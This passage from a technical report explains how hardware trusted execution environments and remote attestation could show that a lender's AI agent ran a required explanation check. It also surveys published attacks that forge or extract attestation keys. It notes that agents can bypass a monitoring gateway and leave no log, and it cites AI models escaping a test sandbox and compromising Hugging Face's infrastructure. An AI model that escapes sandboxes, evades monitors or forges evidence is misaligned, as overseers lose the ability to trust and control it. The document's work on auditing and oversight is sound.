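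In all three designs, untrusted software usually decides when the protected program runs. SGX leaves scheduling to the operating system. AMD acknowledges that under SEV a hypervisor can always refuse to run a virtual machine. In TrustZone, the normal world typically schedules the secure world. The hardware therefore doesn't stop the lender from skipping the check for awkward refusals.

### Related technologies

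Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) resemble SEV-SNP more than SGX because they protect a whole virtual machine. An Intel software module sits between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX for complex software, but TDX requires trust in the entire guest operating system.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also protects virtual machines, and Arm calls the protected ones realms. It adds two processor states to TrustZone's two. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists CCA as not yet available from cloud providers.

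AWS Nitro Enclaves run code in a virtual machine that Amazon's hypervisor isolates from the customer's own, and Amazon signs the attestation. The customer's administrators can't log in to the enclave, but the verifier has to trust Amazon, whereas SEV-SNP and TDX are meant to keep the cloud company out too. A's verifier might accept having to trust Amazon, because Amazon has little reason to fake a pass and the lender does have one.

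A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or equivalent firmware, that stores hashes of the software a computer loads and signs them on request. It does not run the clause check or protect the check's memory, so an administrator could alter the check in memory after the TPM had recorded the correct hash.

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large language models, need their own protection because the main processor's TEE does not automatically cover them. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, a protected virtual machine on the main processor encrypts the data it exchanges with the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup where the verifier gets one report from Intel's TDX and another from the GPU. According to Chrapek and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 leaves GPU memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted,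 and the newer Blackwell generation fixes both.

### Which designs include remote attestation

| Design | What it isolates | What the verifier must trust | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | Part of one program | Intel processor, enclave code | Built in |
| SEV, SEV-ES | A virtual machine, without full memory integrity | AMD chip, the whole virtual machine, a well-meaning hypervisor | Built in, at launch only |
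| SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD chip, the whole virtual machine | Built in, at any time |
| TDX | A virtual machine | Intel processor and TDX module, the whole virtual machine | Built in, with help from an SGX enclave |
| CCA | A virtual machine | Arm-based chip and its realm software, the whole virtual machine | Built in |
| Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's | Amazon's hardware and hypervisor, the enclave's contents | Built in, signed by Amazon |
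| TrustZone | A device's secure world | Chip, start-up code, secure monitor, trusted operating system, service | None as standard |
| TPM | Only its own keys and records | TPM, the earliest start-up code | Built in, for recorded software |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | Data and computation on the GPU | GPU and its firmware, plus the processor's TEE | Built in, alongside the processor's report |

An SEV attestation report made when a virtual machine launches predates every decision that the machine will check, so it can't contain a commitment to A's letter. AMD's paper describes SEV-SNP reports that meet the clause check's needs, because the virtual machine can request them at any time and include data of its choosing.

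*Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022), a survey, finds that SGX has a complete built-in protocol for remote attestation but that TrustZone has no way to attest the software in its secure world. TrustZone-M, the version for microcontrollers, at least supports a root of trust that developers can build on. Arm's guide also describes a private key unique to each chip, stored in write-once memory. A device maker could write a service that signs measurements with such a key. The verifier would then need the maker to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine device, and would have to trust the maker's signing service.

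### What fits where, and how much slower it runs

Any of these TEEs can run a clause check that compares dates, reason codes and a debt ratio, or a scoring model that adds up points for a dozen factors. Large language models need far more memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues put the parameters of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model, at 8 gigabytes even in a compressed format. A server processor can run a model of that size inside SGX or TDX, but larger models and heavy traffic need a GPU.

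Recent benchmarks mostly test language models. Chrapek and colleagues, with support and hardware from Intel, ran Llama2 on ordinary processors and on a rented H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two other models on Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, used NVIDIA's newer B200.

| Hardware | Model | Slowdown in protected mode | Source |
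|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon Gold 6530, SGX | Llama2 7B | 4.8–6.2% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Intel Xeon Gold 6530, TDX | Llama2 7B | 5.5–10.7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% lower throughput | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100, TDX | Mistral-7B | 21.8% longer to first token, 15.0% lower throughput | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| One H100, TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.8% longer to first token, 17.5% lower throughput | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
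| Four B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

A token is a word or part of a word. Wang, Waqas and Smith report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the confidential-computing throughput. A lender would therefore need that much extra capacity to keep its output the same.

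The low B200 figures depend on careful configuration. With standard software, Asad and Grunseid measured penalties of 30–40%. They traced much of this to the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU and adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a synthetic test, a step that sent 181 separate commands took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode, but only 1.04 times as long when they bundled the commands into one. The same problem might explain part of the larger H100 slowdowns, but Wang, Waqas and Smith did not profile their system at that level.

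*EnclaveX* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 and found that the performance penalty shrank as batches and inputs grew. It also reports that NVIDIA's GPUs do not yet support TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-IO, two technologies meant to reduce the overhead of moving data between a protected virtual machine and a device.

A lender that handles applications one at a time has small batches. For Llama2 7B, Chrapek and colleagues calculated that a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a processor with TDX when batches were small, but the difference disappeared at a batch size of 128. They found that SGX performed well on a single processor but much worse across two, with overheads of up to 230%.

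None of these slowdowns would endanger a 24-hour deadline. Memory encryption should barely slow a points-based scoring model, because the model does so little work. Fixed delays, such as starting the enclave and obtaining a report, probably matter more, but Asad and Grunseid left both out of their measurements.

### A clause check on a phone

Suppose the lender offers an app that assesses applications on A's phone, so that her payslips never leave it. Phones commonly have Arm processors with TrustZone, so the natural design is to put the clause check in the secure world and the lender's app in the normal world. The app sends the decision and the letter to the check, which returns a signed result. The lender can't alter the check by updating its app.

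The lender would need the phone maker's cooperation to install the check in the secure world and to attest it. The maker has no stake in A's loan, so it is more credible than the lender as the party protecting the check. But the payslip data still come through the normal world, where malicious software or A herself could falsify them.

Moving the language model into the secure world as well would be much harder. Phones speed up such models with a neural processing unit (NPU), which usually belongs to the normal world. *FlexServe* (2026) reports that a model's computation took 30.06 seconds on the main processor in the secure world, compared with 1.94 seconds with the NPU in the normal world.

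Wang, Shi and colleagues built TZ-LLM to close this gap. Their system lends the NPU to the secure world for individual jobs and loads parts of the model while computing with others. To keep the trusted computing base small, they put only about 1,000 lines of driver code in the secure world and left the full driver, an estimated 60,000 lines, outside. Compared with an unprotected version, the system took 5.2–28.3% longer to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3–4.9% more slowly. They designed it to stop users from copying the model and tested it on an Orange Pi development board with a Rockchip processor, not on a phone. For now, a phone maker could more realistically run only the small clause check in the secure world, but the resulting report would not identify which model made the decision.

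### The best fit for the lender's server

On a server, SGX suits the lender's clause check best if the check needs only the rules and the scoring model. A's verifier would have to review a small program, plus Gramine if the lender uses it, instead of a complete operating system. SGX performs poorly across two processors, but the check fits easily on one.

SEV-SNP or TDX would be the second choice, for example if the lender has AMD servers or the check depends on software that is hard to run under SGX. The lender should then remove everything the check doesn't need from the virtual machine, including every login account. If the contract also requires evidence of which language model ran, the model needs a protected virtual machine, and a large model also needs a confidential GPU. The clause check can stay in a separate enclave, out of the agent's reach.

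Renting the server would also keep the lender's staff from tampering with the hardware. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* lists Azure, Google Cloud and Alibaba as providers of SGX.

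## What an attestation report contains and how it is checked

If the lender runs its clause check in an SGX enclave or an SEV-SNP virtual machine, the program requests an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote, from the hardware once the check has approved the letter to A. The SGX and SEV-SNP formats both put each piece of information in a fixed place, so A's verifier can read the report without the lender's help.

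### The fields of an SGX quote and an SEV-SNP report

An SEV-SNP report is 1,184 bytes long. An SGX quote has a 48-byte header, a 384-byte body, and a signature section that varies in length because it usually includes certificates.

| Information | SGX quote | SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the program | MRENCLAVE, 32 bytes | MEASUREMENT, 48 bytes |
| Hash of the developer's signing key | MRSIGNER, 32 bytes | ID_KEY_DIGEST, 48 bytes (optional) |
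| Security version of the platform | CPUSVN, 16 bytes | REPORTED_TCB, 8 bytes |
| Debug setting | One bit in ATTRIBUTES, 16 bytes | One bit in POLICY, 8 bytes |
| Data chosen by the enclave | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |
| Signature over the fields above | 64 bytes | In a 512-byte field |
| Certificate chain | Usually attached | Supplied separately |

MRENCLAVE covers everything the processor loads into the enclave at the start, while MRSIGNER only identifies the developer who signed the program. A verifier that checked only MRSIGNER would accept any program the lender had signed, including one that always outputs "passed".

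In SEV-SNP, MEASUREMENT covers the memory contents that the host loads at launch of the virtual machine. In many installations that is little more than start-up firmware, and the clause check is on a disk that the machine opens later. The measured firmware then has to verify a hash of the operating system, and the operating system has to verify a hash of the disk. If either verification is missing, the lender can change the program on the disk without changing the measurement.

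The security version identifies the platform's firmware. Intel and AMD raise it when they fix a vulnerability, and the verifier sets a minimum. The debug bit shows whether an enclave is in debug mode, which lets an operator read or change its memory. An SEV-SNP report also gives the privilege level (VMPL) for which it was requested. If the lender runs the clause check at the highest level and the agent at the lowest, the verifier should require the highest, VMPL 0. Otherwise the agent could request a report itself and fill in the data field.

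In SEV-SNP, a security processor on the chip signs the report with a key called the VCEK. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEK. In SGX, the processor gives the clause check a local report that only enclaves on the same machine can verify. Intel's Quoting Enclave checks the local report and signs the quote with a key that certificates connect to Intel's root key. The verifier should get the root key from a source other than the lender. Someone who stole a signing key could forge every field.

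Cloud companies arrange the same information differently. The AWS Nitro attestation document that Jin and colleagues use contains a hash of the whole enclave image, a hash of the application code, a timestamp, the certificates and up to 512 bytes of data that the enclave supplies.

### Building the report for A's refusal

The report depends on three values:

*m* = Hash(program and configuration, as loaded)

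*d* = Hash(*n*, *x*, *y*, *e*, *r*)

*σ* = Sign(*k*, *m*, *d*, other fields)

Here *n* is the verifier's nonce, *x* is A's application, *y* is the decision, *e* is the explanation, *r* is the verdict of the clause check, and *k* is the platform's private key. The measurement *m* identifies the program, the commitment *d* ties the report to one case, and the signature *σ* covers both *m* and *d*.

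The lender could change anything left out of *d*. Without *r*, for example, it could present a failure as a pass. Jin and colleagues designed their commitment to cover both the input and the response, but in the sample document on their project page the hash covers only the response. If the lender also hashed only the response and sent identical refusals to a thousand applicants, a report made for one applicant would match the refusals sent to all the others.

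The program also has to specify exactly which bytes it hashes. If it just joined the fields together, "12" followed by "3" would give the same hash as "1" followed by "23". Writing each field's length before it avoids this. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) requires every such hash to come with a rule that specifies the exact bytes. A therefore needs to keep the original payslip file, because opening and resaving it may change the hash.

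The lender and A's verifier could then proceed as follows:

1. When A applies, her verifier sends the lender a nonce of 32 random bytes.
2. The agent refuses the application and writes that A's debt ratio is 46% against a limit of 40%.
3. The clause check receives the nonce, application, refusal and letter. It confirms that there is a letter and recalculates the ratio from the application.
4. It outputs the verdict "letter attached; debt ratio 46%, limit 40%: passed".
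5. It computes *d*, places it in the 64-byte data field and requests the report.
6. The lender sends the report and the verdict to A's verifier.

A 32-byte hash leaves half of the data field free. Hashing may not keep A's data private. Sokolov warns that someone who can guess an amount or a supplier's name can test the guess against a published hash. Nobody can test a guess about A's income without the nonce, so keeping the nonce secret helps.

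### Verifying the report

A's verifier carries out these steps:

1. It follows the certificates to Intel's or AMD's root key and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
2. It verifies *σ*.
3. It rejects the report if debug mode is on, the security version is too low or, for SEV-SNP, the privilege level is wrong.
4. It compares *m* with the measurement of the clause check that the contract specifies.
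5. It recomputes *d* from its own nonce, A's copy of the application, the refusal and letter that A received, and the verdict. The result must equal the value in the data field.
6. It confirms that the nonce has not expired and that no earlier report used it.
7. It reads the verdict. A report with the verdict "failed" is just as valid as one with "passed".

The failing check depends on what the lender does:

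| The lender's action | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Edits the letter after the clause check ran | *d* does not match A's letter |
| Changes the program so that it always outputs "passed" | *m* does not match the reference |
| Writes the expected *m* into the altered program's report | The signature is invalid |
| Sends an old report for the same application and letter | *d* does not match the new nonce |
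| Runs the right program in debug mode | The debug bit is set |

Jin and colleagues tried modifying the guardrail's code, one byte of the attestation document and the agent's response. Verification detected the changed code through the measurement, the changed document through the signature and the changed response through the commitment. Generating an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and verifying it about 5, so the lender could generate a new report for every refusal with little delay.

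An edited letter and a replayed report both produce a wrong *d*. To tell them apart, a verifier can recompute *d* with the nonces it issued earlier. Alternatively, the clause check could put the nonce in the first 32 bytes of the data field and the hash in the other 32, so the verifier can check each separately.

The nonce also limits when the check could have run. If A's verifier issues it at noon on Monday and receives the report at nine on Tuesday, the clause check computed *d* between those times. The verifier can establish this with its own clock, without relying on the lender's. But if the verifier issues its first nonce a month later, when A complains, the lender can run the check on the old file and obtain a fresh report. That report would not be evidence that the check ran before the letter went out. If the contract requires the check to run before the letter is sent, the verifier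 needs to issue the nonce before then too.

### Where the reference measurement comes from

The verifier can only interpret *m* by comparing it with the measurement of a known program. Jin and colleagues mention that the verifier can compute this reference measurement from an enclave image that the developer released, or from one rebuilt from the source code. With a released image, a match shows that the lender ran the file it published, but not that the file came from the source code that A's experts read.

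Rebuilding works only if the build is reproducible. Compiling the same source code twice often gives different files, because the tools may record the time, folder names or the order in which they processed files. One different byte is enough to change *m*. To make the build reproducible, the lender fixes the versions of the compiler and every library, sets the recorded times to a constant and publishes the build instructions. Anyone who follows them should get the same file and the same *m*.

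A is unlikely to compile anything herself, but a consumer organisation or an audit firm could inspect each version once, rebuild it and publish the measurement for all applicants. The inspector should also look for settings that the program loads after launch. For example, if the 40% limit is in a separate file, *m* stays the same when the lender changes the limit to 30%. The limit should be part of the measured image, or the program should include it in *d*.

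A report can be fresh even though its measurement is old. The clause check may request a report for every refusal, but *m* still describes what the platform loaded at launch, perhaps months earlier. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) criticise most current practice for checking a system at only one moment, usually start-up. A program that passes that check may later load unauthorised code without changing the measurement. Their draft, from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, proposes repeatedly collecting evidence about the platform, the software image and the running system. The lender could reduce the problem with less effort by starting a new enclave each day and keeping it too simple to load other code.

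### The IETF's roles and token format

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a general architecture for this process in a 2023 document, RFC 9334. It defines seven roles, five of which matter for A's loan:

- The **Attester** produces evidence about its own state. Here that is the lender's platform with the clause check on it.
- The **Endorser** vouches for the hardware and its keys, as AMD or Intel does.
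- The **Reference Value Provider** supplies the expected measurements, for example the audit firm that rebuilt the program.
- The **Verifier** compares the evidence with the endorsements and reference values and issues a result.
- The **Relying Party** acts on the result. In this case that is A.

One organisation can perform several of these functions. A lender that supplied both the evidence and the reference values could make any program match. If it also ran the Verifier, it could decide what A is told. Spina and colleagues recommend putting the software that checks the evidence inside the TEE or next to it, so that details such as memory layouts stay private and only a signed result leaves. This suits a company that monitors its own machines, but A would also need an attestation report for the checking software. Otherwise, she would have to take the lender's word for the result.

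RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish freshness: nonces, timestamps from synchronised clocks, and epoch identifiers. An epoch identifier is a value that changes periodically and that many parties can use, so a verifier doesn't need a separate exchange with each machine. For one applicant, a nonce is the simplest choice.

RFC 9711, from 2025, defines the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed set of named statements called claims. Standard claims include the issue time (`iat`), the expiry time (`exp`) and the verifier's nonce (`eat_nonce`). A token has room for much more readable information than a 64-byte field. The clause check could write its verdict into a token and put the token's hash in the hardware report.

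IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026) says that RFC 9711 has no claims specific to AI, and proposes some for a model's weights, the origin of its training and the agent's permissions. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. Both are Internet-Drafts, which expire within six months unless updated. The lender would probably have to define its own claim for the verdict of a clause check.

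### An experiment with an emulated security chip

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute tested whether a record of an agent's action could be bound to evidence about the platform. The record, called an action evidence package, includes who authorised the action and what happened. The experiment closely resembles the loan case on a small scale, with the recorded outcome in place of A's letter.

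Sokolov used software that emulates a TPM on a single workstation. In a simulated start-up, Sokolov filled four of the registers in which a TPM accumulates hashes, using one to represent the AI model. A program then hashed the outcome of an invented action, combined this hash with a fresh nonce, and put the result in a data field of the TPM's signed statement. This field serves the same purpose as the data field in an SGX quote. A minimal verifier checked the signature, the data field and the registers.

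| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected state, fresh nonce | Attested | Valid signature, registers match the reference |
| Different hash in the model's register | Contested | Valid signature, registers differ from the reference |
| First statement replayed against a new nonce | Expired | Nonce check fails |
| Forged outcome shown with the first statement | Rejected | Data field does not match |

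The second case is the most useful for an auditor because the agent's own record looks normal. Sokolov keeps authorisation and platform state as separate parts of the verdict, so the verdict on this action would be "Authorised, Contested". The invented action was always authorised, and the experiment varied only the platform's state.

Sokolov describes the result as a demonstration of feasibility and "not a hardware-rooted guarantee". The paper lists five reasons for caution:

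- The TPM was emulated in software.
- The verifier did not check a manufacturer's certificates.
- The action was invented.
- The match between the verdicts and the IETF's vocabulary is provisional.
- The experiment tried only one way of reaching each verdict. The "swapped model", for instance, was a changed hash, and no model file was involved.

The paper adds that a binding shows which outcome went with which platform state, but doesn't make the outcome repeatable if the model's output varies between runs. Hashing A's letter has the same limitation.

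Sokolov's August 2026 draft replaced the improvised verifier with Veraison, an open-source implementation of the Verifier role, and kept the emulated TPM. Veraison returned "affirming" for the expected state. It returned "contraindicated" when a register contained a different outcome and when Sokolov flipped one byte of the signed statement.

However, Veraison's reference scheme for TPMs did not compare the nonce in the statement with the one it had issued. Sokolov did not submit a replayed statement in this run, but concludes that an old statement with a valid signature and matching registers could get an affirming result. The proposed fix is to extract the nonce from the signed data and reject the statement if the nonces don't match. A's verifier should therefore test its software with an old report before relying on it, even if the software comes from a respected project.

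### What TRACE records

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for records about AI agents. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing vendor, leads the project with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as collaborators. OPAQUE introduced TRACE in June 2026, and on 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance for the project. OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation initially named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that their statements no longer mention the coalition.

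Each TRACE record is an EAT. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `model` | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| `runtime` | Type of TEE and measurement |
| `policy` | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the software enforced them |
| `data_class` | Sensitivity of the data, such as "confidential" |
| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the tool-call log and number of calls |
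| `build_provenance` | Service that built the software, and a hash |
| `appraisal` | Verifier's result |
| `transparency` | Link to an entry in a public register that only allows additions |
| `cnf` | Public key for checking signatures |

A hardware report has no separate fields for most of this. `build_provenance` can help a verifier that cannot rebuild the program, but the verifier must then trust the build service. The public register would make it harder for a lender to replace a record after A complains. No field holds an explanation or the verdict of a clause check.

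The sample also shows why a verifier must compare dates. Its `iat` value corresponds to 23 June 2025, but the link to the register is dated 23 June 2026. The mismatch does no harm in documentation because the hashes are only placeholders, but a program that checked only whether each field was present and correctly formatted would accept the sample.

TRACE's reference implementation is a gateway called cMCP. Agents often call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and software. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026) describes how the gateway intercepts these calls:

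1. At start-up, it puts a hash of the operator's rules into the hardware report.
2. For each tool call, a program in the TEE decides whether to allow it, block it or remove part of the data.
3. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a chain of hashes, in which each entry depends on the one before.
4. At the end of the session, it signs the record with a key that stays in the TEE. The corresponding public key is in `cnf`.

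Signing many records with one attested key is faster than requesting a hardware report for each one. But it makes freshness harder to judge, because the gateway accepts a hardware report for 24 hours by default. A's verifier would need its nonce in the signed record itself to rule out a replay.

The verifier has to check the gateway's mode and platform as well as the signature. In "enforcing" mode the gateway blocks forbidden calls, in "advisory" mode it logs them but lets them through, and in "silent" mode it neither logs nor blocks them. A software mode for machines without a TEE produces records that are "signed only (no hardware proof)", according to the directory entry *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*.

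### Can TRACE "prove what they actually did"?

In OPAQUE's August announcement (2026), chief executive Aaron Fulkerson concedes that people may not always be able to predict how agents reason, but claims that "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did".

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), by the lead of the TRACE project at OPAQUE, makes a narrower claim. A record currently covers what happens at the gateway: which tools the agent called, the decision the rules produced for each call, and which rules the gateway had loaded. It does not prove that the rules are right. The tool's own server is outside the attested area, and extending attestation to it is future work.

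For the lender, a TRACE record could show that the agent called the scoring model before refusing A, but not that the scoring server ran the declared model or returned the correct score. If the agent sent A's letter without going through the gateway, the record would not contain the letter.

OPAQUE's announcement cites an incident in which OpenAI's models found an unexpected way out of a restricted test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OPAQUE is right that a written sandbox policy doesn't prove that the sandbox held. But a gateway records only the calls that reach it, so agents that find another way out leave no entries in its log.

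The backers' claim would be reasonable if "what they actually did" meant the tool calls that passed through the gateway, but it is too strong as a claim about everything an agent did. Sokolov's draft is more careful, noting that binding the same kind of record to a platform does not turn a self-reported action into an independently observed fact. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that TRACE's documentation also excludes a model's internal chain of thought. So A could not learn from even a complete record of tool calls why the agent chose the debt ratio as its reason.

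### The sentence that a valid report supports

If the hardware's protection held and the program is sound, the report on A's refusal supports this sentence:

> After the verifier issued its nonce and before it received the report, the program with measurement *m* processed this application, refusal and letter, and produced the verdict "letter attached; debt ratio 46%, limit 40%: passed".

Several similar sentences do not follow:

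- **"The lender's agent made this decision."** The clause check received the refusal and the letter as inputs. A clerk or a template could have produced them.
- **"A's debts take 46% of her income."** The program calculated the ratio from the application and did not check whether the income on it was true.
- **"The agent refused A because of her debt ratio."** The verdict would have been the same if the scoring model had taken off the most points for her change of address.
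- **"The lender checks every refusal."** The report covers one refusal and contains no information about the others.
- **"The lender complied with the clause."** The program tested whether a letter existed and whether its arithmetic was right, which leaves parts (b), (c) and (d) of the clause untested.

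## How attestation has been forged and what trust remains

A valid report on A's refusal is evidence about the clause check only if the hardware's protection held. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke that protection on Intel and AMD servers, some with equipment worth less than $1,000 and others with software alone. The attacks require either physical access to the server or control of its most privileged software, and a lender that owns its server has both.

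### Leaked secrets, altered results and stolen keys

If secrets leak from an enclave, someone might learn the lender's scoring model or A's income, but the verdict on her letter is still correct. If someone alters the computation after the right program starts, the chip signs "passed" for a letter that should have failed.

Someone who steals the signing key can forge a report without running the check. A lender with the key could write a report containing the published measurement, the verifier's fresh nonce, A's real application and letter, and the verdict "passed", and stating that debug mode was off and the firmware was current. The signature would be valid, so every step of the verification would succeed. The lender could keep forging reports for other refusals, on any computer, until someone revoked the key.

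An attacker who obtains a leaked signing key can forge attestation reports. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, so an attacker who can read protected memory can take them. AMD uses a separate security processor to sign SEV-SNP reports, which makes its key harder to reach this way.

### Physical attacks on server memory

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access to a server could observe which memory addresses an enclave used. The equipment for such attacks was usually estimated to cost about $170,000, but three physical attacks published in 2025 cost far less.

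The WireTap attack extracts the SGX attestation key (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). The extraction took less than 45 minutes (SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*). Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory. Intel acknowledges that both attacks can be used against SGX attestation keys.

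Battering RAM also affects AMD's SEV-SNP and lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory (The Hacker News, 2025). The owner of an AMD server might therefore be able to restore an old count of missing letters.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with a fully trusted "UpToDate" status and could use them to sign SGX or TDX reports for programs that ran without any protection. A verifier that required current firmware would still have accepted these forgeries. They also passed off an attestation from another computer's NVIDIA GPU as their own. A lender with the same ability could forge evidence about both its clause check and its language model.

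Chuang and colleagues obtained a narrower result on AMD servers. They extracted a signing key that software was using inside a protected virtual machine, rather than the key that signs AMD's reports. Anyone who extracted the cMCP gateway's signing key could still sign records of tool calls that never happened.

*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope.

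The weakness comes from how server chips encrypt memory, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to fix with a microcode update. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server design supports 1 TB.

### Attacks that need only software

Software attacks on SEV-SNP go back at least to CacheWarp in 2023, which the blog Unmitigated Risk lists as the first to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. Three attacks published in 2026 are more serious for checking compliance with an explainability clause because they let the attacker forge attestation reports. They use capabilities that SEV-SNP is meant to withstand, so AMD can't dismiss them as physical attacks.

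*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) showed that whoever controls a server's hypervisor and start-up firmware can forge reports. The attacker can also run a virtual machine in debug mode without SEV-SNP detecting it. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack succeeded every time. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) achieved similar results from the hypervisor in 1 to 25 milliseconds. In both attacks, the attacker corrupts the protections around the report and a genuine chip signs it, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. *BREAKFAST* traces both attacks to a systemic weakness in the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip, so fixing these two may not end the problem.

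Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which an AMD chip derives its report-signing keys, without the physical access that earlier researchers had needed. AMD derives a different key for each firmware version so that a key stolen from old firmware can't sign reports for newer versions, but an attacker with this secret can derive the keys for all of them. The attack affects EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP.

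Shen and Qin's attack has two stages. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first as a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. AMD told the researchers that the second needed no action because it depends on the first. That answer is reasonable when an outsider attacks a well-maintained server, but the server's owner can reinstall the old firmware. The attestation report is supposed to reveal the downgrade, but the owner can use the stolen secret to forge that report.

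| Attack | Hardware affected | Access and cost | Manufacturer's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Physical, under $1,000 | Out of scope | SecurityWeek, Intel |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical, under €50 | Out of scope (Intel) | KU Leuven, The Hacker News, Intel |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical, under $1,000 | Out of scope | Chuang and colleagues, Intel, AMD |
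| Fabricked | SEV-SNP | Control of hypervisor and start-up firmware | Acknowledged, planned an entry in the public vulnerability list | Schlüter and colleagues |
| BREAKFAST | SEV-SNP on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Control of hypervisor | Acknowledged, issued two entries | Giersfeld and colleagues |
| Milan key extraction | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Control of host software and firmware | No action necessary | Shen and Qin |

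### Who holds the machine

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) separates the developer who writes the software, the host who runs the hardware and the user who sends it data. A lender with its own server is both developer and host. It is also the party the check is supposed to hold to account, so it has a reason to forge its own report. A cloud customer, which uses a TEE to guard against the company hosting its software, has no such reason.

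| Arrangement | Who can open the server and change its firmware | What A has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's own server | The lender | The lender did not attack its own machine |
| An independent cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company did not help the lender, and the report came from its data centre |
| A machine held by an auditor | The auditor | The auditor is honest and looks after the machine |

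An attestation report from the lender's own server adds only a little to the lender's word. Faking one takes deliberate technical fraud rather than an edit to a log, and employees might refuse to take part or might tell someone. But the equipment needed is cheap, and a lender facing penalties over thousands of loan refusals has a much stronger motive than a single disputed loan would suggest.

An independent cloud puts both the hardware and the hypervisor out of the lender's reach. The host carries out the 2026 software attacks, which makes them alarming for ordinary cloud customers. They are less of a concern for A because the lender would need the cloud company or one of its staff to carry them out. This advantage disappears if the lender rents a whole physical server and runs its own hypervisor, or if the company being checked is itself the cloud provider.

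If the check runs on an auditor's machine, A no longer has to worry about the lender tampering with the server, but the auditor could use a physical attack to read the lender's secret scoring model. The TEE then mainly protects the lender. If A fully trusts the auditor, the auditor could run the check on an ordinary computer and sign the result, although attestation would still help others who trust the auditor less. The lender may also be paying the auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient.

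For routine refusals, an independent cloud is the most practical of these arrangements. SGX is still the best fit for a small clause check there, but it is a poor choice on a server the lender owns because it is exposed to all three physical attacks.

### Showing where a report came from

A lender could tell A's verifier that the check runs in a cloud while producing the reports on a machine in its own office. Standard attestation identifies the program and the platform but doesn't reveal who has custody of the machine.

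Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, uses each processor's unique identifier. An organisation signs a certificate for every processor it manages, and the verifier compares the identifier in that certificate with the one in the verified report or the manufacturer's certificates. A lender that extracted a key from its own machine couldn't pass that machine off as the cloud provider's, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the lender's chip. In Sakurai's prototype, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds on Intel systems.

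There are several alternatives:

- AMD can issue a registered cloud company its own kind of signing key for SEV-SNP reports. This ties a report to that company, but Sakurai found no clear way for other organisations to get such keys.
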